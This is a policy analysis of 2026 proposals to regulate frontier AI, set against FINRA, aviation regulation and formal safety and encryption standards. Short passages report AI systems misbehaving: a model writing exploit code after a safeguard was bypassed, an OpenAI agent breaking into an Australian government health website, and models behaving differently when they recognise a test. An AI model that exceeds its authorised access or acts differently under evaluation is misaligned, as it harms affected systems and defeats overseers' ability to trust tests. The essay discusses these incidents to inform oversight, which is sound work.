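President Donald Trump took a much lighter approach to AI in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for assessing the strongest models before release. A developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two sides could choose those partners together.

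The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The tests are classified, and the order doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework, which was due by 1 August. A developer may learn how its own model did, but customers and competitors can't see where the threshold is. The definition of a covered model also leaves out biological weapons, the danger for which developers' own thresholds are most similar.

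The order has almost none of FINRA's features. Developers don't have to take part, the agencies write no rules for their conduct, and a company that releases a model without asking faces no penalty. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

In the same month, however, the government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed them under export controls days after their launch, TechCentral reports. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker competing models could do the same, but it had to disable both of its own models worldwide. It restored them two weeks later,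 after a negotiation it described as having no rules, protocol or playbook.

The government had used a power about as severe as expulsion from FINRA, but without the published rules and appeals that go with expulsion. This gave developers their own reason to want a regulator, because a predictable test would harm them less than another overnight shutdown.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew.

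AI developers would provide most of the money, which Hassabis thought necessary to attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

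At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The proposal therefore starts without FINRA's compulsory membership but leads towards something similar. Hassabis expected companies to join early because having a model tested would show that it was among the best.

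Hassabis's proposed body resembles FINRA less closely in what it would check. FINRA mostly supervises brokers' conduct and doesn't test each share or bond before they sell it. Hassabis's body would judge individual AI models, so it would need criteria for passing them as well as rules of conduct. It would also need legal backing to keep a failed model off the market, and Hassabis didn't settle how it would enforce its decisions.

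The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day. TechCentral points out that Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The United States could perhaps stop a Chinese company from selling access to an untested model in the country, but it would be much harder to stop people from using a model whose weights anyone can download.

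Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body. Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but other agencies have similar roles. For example, Congress put a private horse racing authority under Federal Trade Commission supervision in 2020. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulator but has no special knowledge of pathogens or software flaws, so it would struggle to tell a weak test from a strong one.

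### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. The draft stalled for lack of support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which is based on reporting by The Information. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), which relays the same reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

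The three companies went ahead without federal oversight. On 24 September The Information reported that they tentatively planned to call their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

The authority's planned work covers several gaps in current practice:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
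- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- clarifying how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The last of these could make a real difference, because anyone can now call themselves an auditor of frontier models. It also creates a conflict of interest, because if developers control the body that certifies auditors, they could favour undemanding ones. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which might itself need certification. 李 notes that the working group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

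In September, the working group had still not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave this to CAISI, the government's testing centre, which some members thought had too few resources. It also had not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

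The companies' existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes guidance, whereas the new authority is meant to have more power to implement standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new authority would solve much. In their view, companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation.

Under the plan, the authority would write rules, as FINRA does, but it would not have a supervisor like FINRA's to approve them. The companies also had not explained what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Without a law requiring membership, a developer could resign from the authority and continue to sell its models.

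### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, but not Microsoft or Amazon. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent models from breaking into other systems.
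2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. The accord doesn't specify how good the controls have to be. If a company intends its filter to block 80 percent of requests for help with hacking, and it does, an auditor could report that the filter works as intended, even though the remaining 20 percent might be enough to cause serious harm.

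The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord currently creates no legal duties, but according to its text, as quoted by CNA, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

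FINRA employs examiners instead of relying on brokers to police each other, and those examiners can demand records that a competitor would never see. The accord gives Google no right to inspect OpenAI's controls, and a company that suspected a competitor of breaking its promise could do little except complain in public.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed to do.

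| Step for each company | Due |
|---|---|
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

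These dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the promises don't include a date for finishing an audit or a duty to publish one. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first. Each company will write its own minimum, because the White House statement quoted by CNA refers to "minimum internal standards".

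The table below compares the year's proposals with FINRA.

| | Who must take part | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Almost all brokers who deal with the public | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| June order | Nobody | Federal agencies, for a classified cyber test | Federal agencies | None |
| Hassabis's proposal | Nobody at first; later, developers of frontier models for the US market | A new body with federal backing | The new body | Eventually, no US release without a pass |
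| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | The authority, with no government supervisor | Outside testers and certified auditors; its own role undecided | Not announced |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Each company, with shared standards to follow | Internal teams and outside auditors | None |

By December 2026, none of the plans had FINRA's combination of compulsory membership, government-approved rules and penalties. Hassabis's proposal came closest, but only in its later stage.

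### Safety body or cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies setting them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

A safety rule can protect large companies from competition even if no one intends it to. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 percent. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would help the smallest companies, but a medium-sized company about to reach the frontier could still face a large new cost just as it became a serious competitor.

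The complaint became sharper in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. He asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could have certain safety discussions. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, but he is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines, so his view matters to any plan that needs the administration's support.

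Critics on both sides of American politics objected to large AI companies' request for an exemption. In the left-leaning Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse. In October the Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to discuss safety. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for cooperation against catastrophic risk. They pointed to an earlier statement by the US authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity.

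If AI companies adopt a common test for biological dangers, they are doing what standards bodies have always done, and each can still compete on price and quality. An agreement to train models more slowly is much harder to defend, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce can keep prices high. But it might be the more valuable agreement if the dangers are as serious as Amodei believes. That is a reason to let a government decide on a slowdown, since it can consider the interests of customers and smaller competitors as well as the danger.

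FINRA's history also shows why a supervisor matters. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the court let the exchange fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC supervised the rates. The planned authority would have no such supervisor, so trying to exclude a developer from the market would be legally riskier.

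The authority could reduce the risk by admitting its critics. A 2004 US law limits the antitrust damages that a standards body may have to pay if it notifies the government of its work. To qualify, the body must be open, balance different interests and seek consensus. The law does not protect the companies that take part. A closed group of three developers would probably not qualify, but an organisation that gave Cohere and independent experts a real vote might. Giving them a vote would also answer Gomez better than promising good intentions.

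### Can a voluntary body enforce anything?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". According to TechCentral, he compares the approach with the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. He argues that their standards worked because ignoring them had real consequences. He also warns that a process limited to the companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act.

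Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary tests and making them compulsory once they work. This would reduce the risk of a government requiring a bad test from the start, which could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. But the companies would help decide when the tests were ready, and they would have commercial reasons to delay that decision for years. A fixed date would make the promise of compulsory testing more credible.

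At the G7 summit in June, AI executives offered to share some oversight duties with governments through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* proposes that governments accept the offer and give the standards legal force.

Existing law might already give the authority's standards some force. Under California's SB 53, a developer that wrote the authority's rules on incident reporting into its safety framework would have to follow them. It could later remove the rules, but it would have to do so publicly.

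A self-regulatory body can also pay salaries that a government agency can't, and its staff may know more about the models. These are good reasons to involve the industry in designing tests, but they don't justify letting it decide what happens to a company that fails one. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

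### An aviation regulator for AI

Amodei worked with Google and OpenAI on self-regulation but had asked for something stronger in June. In an essay on his website, he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Hassabis's plan, because Amodei's agency could block a model from its first day.

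The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal in which qualified third parties would test models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then stop a release or withdraw a model already in use. The FAA used a similar power in 2019 when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

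The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a government agency can depend heavily on the industry it regulates. The FAA had let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work, and it certified the aircraft with the faulty system that contributed to two fatal crashes. An AI agency would be even more tempted to delegate, because so many of the people who can test frontier models work for the developers.

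Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared with members of Congress, was more cautious than the essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

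On 30 November Amodei published a more demanding outline that included evaluators inside companies, compulsory safety thresholds, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that critics still found this too weak. Representative Greg Casar, for example, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

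### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have proposed. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
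|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Every advanced model needs approval before release | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

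The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills keep private checkers, as FINRA does, but make the checks compulsory and put a government regulator above the checkers. They could use some outside groups' expertise without letting developers run the system. The SAFE AI Act relies more on the government's own staff. This avoids using auditors who depend on their clients for income, but the government would have to recruit and keep enough people who understand the models.

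The SAFE AI Act would also regulate the speed of development more strictly than any of the voluntary plans. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into building them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or companies. Jacobs argued in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "no industry gets to police itself" and that AI should not be an exception.

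Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, a long wait given how quickly new models are now released. However, the regulator would need some of that time to write its standards, and the EU's experience shows the risk of a law taking effect before its standards are ready.

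The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics changed. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. The revision may also have lost the bill its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

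Small drafting details can decide whether a bill covers the events that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, so it may not cover the breach, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

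Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump opposes measures that could slow the AI industry, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law before 2029 is therefore possible but would need either Trump's consent or that many Republicans to vote against him.

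### Australia's plan

The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would make safety and security requirements compulsory for frontier AI companies operating in the country. It calls them the Australian AI Standards, although they would be laws and not formal standards from a standards body. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

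- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice. Most of the duties resemble what developers already promise voluntarily. The main change is that developers could no longer withdraw from them and stay in the market.

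The plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and its review recommended considering both compulsory reporting with deadlines and protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. Protections could help because a developer that expects a large fine for admitting a mistake has a reason to keep quiet, but too much protection would let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting itself.

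The Australian government did not publish draft legislation with its announcement. It still had to define a frontier AI company, a serious risk and a reportable incident, and to decide how much access independent evaluators would get. Australia also has less bargaining power than the United States or the EU, because a developer that found the rules too burdensome could release its newest model there late or not at all. Requirements similar to those in larger markets would make that less likely, since a developer could reuse much of its evidence of compliance.

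## Whether formal standardisation suits frontier models

Governments often leave standards bodies to work out details like those missing from Australia's plan, and these bodies have a good record with products such as gas stoves and factory machinery. Frontier models are harder to standardise, though some parts of the problem are more familiar than others.

### When formal standards work

Experience in older fields suggests five conditions for a successful safety standard:

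- The product changes slowly enough for a committee to write the standard and for companies to use it.
- Testers can measure the property that matters, such as how often a valve sticks.
- Engineers know the main ways in which the product fails.
- Enough experts outside the companies that make the product understand it.
- Companies have a reason to comply, such as a law, a customer's demand or the cost of an accident.

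A standard can succeed without fully meeting all five. People rely on standards for industrial safety systems, which contain software whose failure rate nobody can measure well, and for encryption, which faces attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Failure rates under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe. It covers functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly. For example, a system might close the valve that feeds a chemical tank when a sensor detects high pressure in the tank. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* distinguishes between what the system must do, such as closing the valve within two seconds, and how likely it must be to do it when needed.

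IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels for the likelihood of failure, which Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets out in full. The levels use the chance of failing when needed for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly failure rate for systems that act more often or run continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
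|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

If the pressure rises too high once every ten years, and the plant's operator and regulator will tolerate a burst tank once in 50,000 years, the system may fail only once in 5,000 demands, so it needs level 3. The operator and regulator decide how many burst tanks are tolerable, and the table turns that decision into a target for engineers.

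Engineers can then calculate whether a valve is good enough. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per hour and staff test the valve every T hours, its average chance of failing when needed is about λT/2, because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one hidden fault per million hours and a test once a year (8,760 hours), the chance is about 0.0044, in the range for level 2. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.0004, in the range for level 3. The fault rate comes from records of many similar valves.

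A programming error, unlike wear in a valve, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever a certain input arrives. A second copy of the program is no use as a backup because it contains the same error. According to the software company itemis, the failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware faults, since nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to mistakes in a specification or a program. To limit these mistakes, each higher level requires stricter development methods and more independent reviewers. At the highest levels, the standard strongly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification.

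A committee can sometimes standardise what it can't measure. Where IEC 61508 can't use a failure rate, it regulates how engineers work. But this approach depends on a specification to check the program against and on methods proven over decades. The developer of a general-purpose model can't specify in advance everything the model should do, and nobody knows how to prove that a language model will never help someone make a pathogen.

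The tank example also assumes that nobody is trying to burst the tank. Suppose a chatbot's filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000, a failure rate that would put a valve on the border between levels 3 and 4. An attacker who automates 10,000 different attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter.

### Eight years of public attack

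Encryption is a closer comparison in this respect, because it also has to withstand people trying to break it. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that now protect most internet traffic. NIST began looking for replacements in 2015, and researchers from 25 countries submitted 82 algorithms, according to NIST (2024). The designs were public, so anyone could try to break one and publish the result.

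NIST narrowed the field to 15 algorithms in 2020, chose four in 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025) calls the method a "public, competition-like process". Unlike ISO, which asks countries to vote, NIST picked the winners itself. The result is therefore better evidence for open testing than for the consensus procedures of standards committees.

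In 2022, about a month after one candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round, researchers showed that an ordinary computer could break it using a single processor core. Dustin Moody, who leads the NIST project, saw this as proof that the process was working, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*. The attack came before anyone had to rely on SIKE. But SIKE had been open to public attack since 2017, so surviving for a few years is weaker evidence of security than it might seem.

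NIST had planned for such surprises. SLH-DSA is a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable, and it is based on different mathematics. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup for ML-KEM.

Checking whether a product follows these standards is fairly easy. A laboratory gives the product known inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. By March 2026 an automated system run by NIST had validated 91 implementations of ML-KEM, 81 of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA, according to Regenscheid (2026). Companies must also send the complete encryption module to an independent accredited laboratory. These tests show that a company has built the algorithm correctly, but the evidence that the algorithm itself is secure comes from the years of public attempts to break it.

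### The lattice results of November 2026

Researchers now also use AI models to attack candidate standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, one of nine signature schemes left in a second NIST competition. HAWK then dropped out of the competition because making it secure again would have left it uncompetitive.

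In November an internal Claude model found a new quantum attack on problems involving structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on such problems being hard. Anthropic showed the results privately to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Anthropic published them on 30 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, released its assessment the same day.

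The group concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the new method could beat earlier ones on much larger versions of some lattice problems. At the sizes used in the standards, it would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

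Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* quotes Anthropic as saying that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The review group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, but also to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also wanted NIST to prioritise standardising a more diverse set of designs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

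Two weeks' notice helped the group respond so fast. Its members also had a precise question to answer: how much computing the attack would need against ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their published sizes. Both algorithms are public, so the cryptographers could study them without a company's permission. A similar scare in April 2024 ended in much the same way. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* describes how experts found an error in a claimed attack on lattices after eight days.

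*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) adds that cryptographers design their systems assuming that any algorithm may one day fail. AI gives them more reason to do so, because a scheme's survival for years mostly shows that human experts couldn't break it, and it may not hold out as long against models that can search for attacks.

METR had no such precise question to answer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October. There was no published number, like a key size, that 21 outsiders could have used to settle whether the risk from misaligned models was low.

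### Frontier models against the five conditions

Developers release frontier models much faster than standards bodies write standards. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and launched Claude Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra after about two months. At one release every two to four months, a developer would release six to twelve models in 24 months, which is only slightly longer than EN 18286 took.

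A standard can work despite rapid releases. Car makers bring out new models every year, and the same crash test works for all of them because they hit the wall in the same way. A rule on how to report an incident would also remain usable through many generations of AI models. Capability tests are harder to standardise, because a new model may be able to do things that the old test doesn't cover.

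Measurement is a greater problem. Testers can count how often a model answers harmful questions, but they can't yet convert that count into a probability of harm the way engineers can with a valve's fault rate. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in a test than in use. Volkswagen engineers created the same problem when they programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but investigators could at least measure those cars' exhaust on the road.

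Some properties are hard to measure because people disagree about what they mean. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for fairness, an employer that selects 50 percent of male applicants and less than 40 percent of female applicants may be discriminating. One of the standards experts they interviewed said a system following this rule would be illegal in the UK. One ISO/IEC technical report on bias avoids the dispute by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not addressing fairness directly.

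Frontier models are still failing in new ways, as the unauthorised access during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed. Encryption can also fail unexpectedly, as SIKE did, but the result is always that someone can read or forge a message with less work than expected. A general-purpose model can also cause unexpected kinds of harm.

Many people outside the companies could help test frontier models, but few have as much access as METR's small team at Anthropic. Outsiders can examine a model more freely if its developer publishes the weights, but the leading American developers keep theirs secret.

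Developers have more reason to comply now that they face possible fines in the EU and California. Pressure from customers is less reliable. In some industries, a few large buyers can make their suppliers get certified, which Roberts and Ziosi call the "New Walmart Effect". But general-purpose models have customers in every sector, so few buyers have that much power over a developer. The experts also doubted the value of certifying a model that keeps changing, and thought it might make more sense to certify the organisation.

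Frontier models thus come closest to meeting the condition on compliance and are furthest from meeting the one on measurement. A law can require companies to test their models, but the requirement doesn't make the tests informative.

### The case for using standards bodies

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made an early case for bringing AI safety into the existing system of international standards bodies. These bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and persuaded companies to pay for environmental improvements. No other institution could easily match that reach, though some companies may adopt a practice without carrying it out well.

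Cihon also thought standards could build trust between competitors. Developers don't want to publish everything about their most advanced systems, and some of that information could be dangerous. A developer could reveal something about its practices, but not its research, by publicly committing to a specific safety standard. Agreement on definitions and measurements can also come before agreement on limits. For example, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced.

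Cihon recognised that market forces can spread standards for products that companies buy and sell, but not for fundamental research or other work far removed from a sale. A bank might insist that its chatbot supplier follows a standard, but has little reason to ask how the supplier tests models it uses only internally.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argue that safety researchers should start working with standards bodies before they have all the answers, because building the institutions takes years. Committees turn loose practices into precise text that other companies can adopt and legislators can refer to, and they can revise a standard faster than a legislature can usually revise a law. In a comment on the article, Cihon warned that standards struggle to influence the most advanced companies. Standards mostly spread good practice from the leaders to other companies, so they may help more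 with the tenth-best developer than with the best.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes a larger role for government institutes that test AI, which have technical staff and depend less on industry. The paper compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. One is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 agreement on AI safety between the EU and ten countries, including the US, the UK and Japan.

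| Who would write the standards | Ability to keep up with AI | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| Countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

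The trade-off between speed and legitimacy is real, but two of the examples are questionable. The paper assigns thresholds to the group with the least legitimacy because its members have similar values. Yet thresholds involve decisions about how much danger to accept, and people in other countries would have to live with the consequences. The paper also assigns interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, to the slowest and least expert group, although it reports that NIST thinks the subject needs more basic science. Incident response plans are a better match, since the US and China could agree on what to do after an accident without agreeing on much else.

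### Faster documents

ISO committees can publish a Technical Specification instead of a full standard. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, but it doesn't go through the enquiry among all member countries. The committee normally reviews it after three years instead of five.

A workshop agreement can be faster still. Companies, universities and other organisations join the workshop directly and approve the text themselves, so they don't need to win over national delegations. A CEN agreement lasts three years, and members can renew it for three more. A workshop could, for example, agree on how developers should report tests of a model's hacking skills. If the method turned out to be poor, the agreement would expire before it had shaped the industry for long.

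The main drawback of documents such as Technical Specifications and workshop agreements is that fewer people have a chance to object to them. They also carry less legal weight, and neither gives a company a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that faster procedures would be fast enough for advanced AI, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

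They recommend dividing the work instead. Standards bodies would write high-level rules on well-understood "trailing-edge" problems, and industry consortia and government institutes would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. For instance, a formal standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and a specification from MLCommons might supply the benchmark. This would use each organisation's strengths, but it would leave the newest dangers to organisations with fewer procedural protections. Government institutes could partly make up for this if they had enough money and access.

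Another possibility is to bypass the established standards bodies, as happened with the internet. ISO tried to write standards for it, but engineers preferred those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and more flexible organisation. Roberts and Ziosi don't think the example applies well to AI, because companies wanted internet standards for their own networks, whereas safety standards depend more on governments, which already work with the established bodies.

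A shortage of experts can delay even a short document. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board postponed new JTC 21 projects that weren't directly linked to the AI Act request, though it recognised that some met a market need. The pause was to last until the committee had finished the enquiries on the requested standards, including dealing with the comments. A proposal for a standard on frontier models would probably have had to wait too.

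### Capture, lock-in and poor measurement

Large companies can afford to dominate a committee. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, by which time a two-year project is nearly over. Inviting more people can also slow the work, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions that the committee had almost settled.

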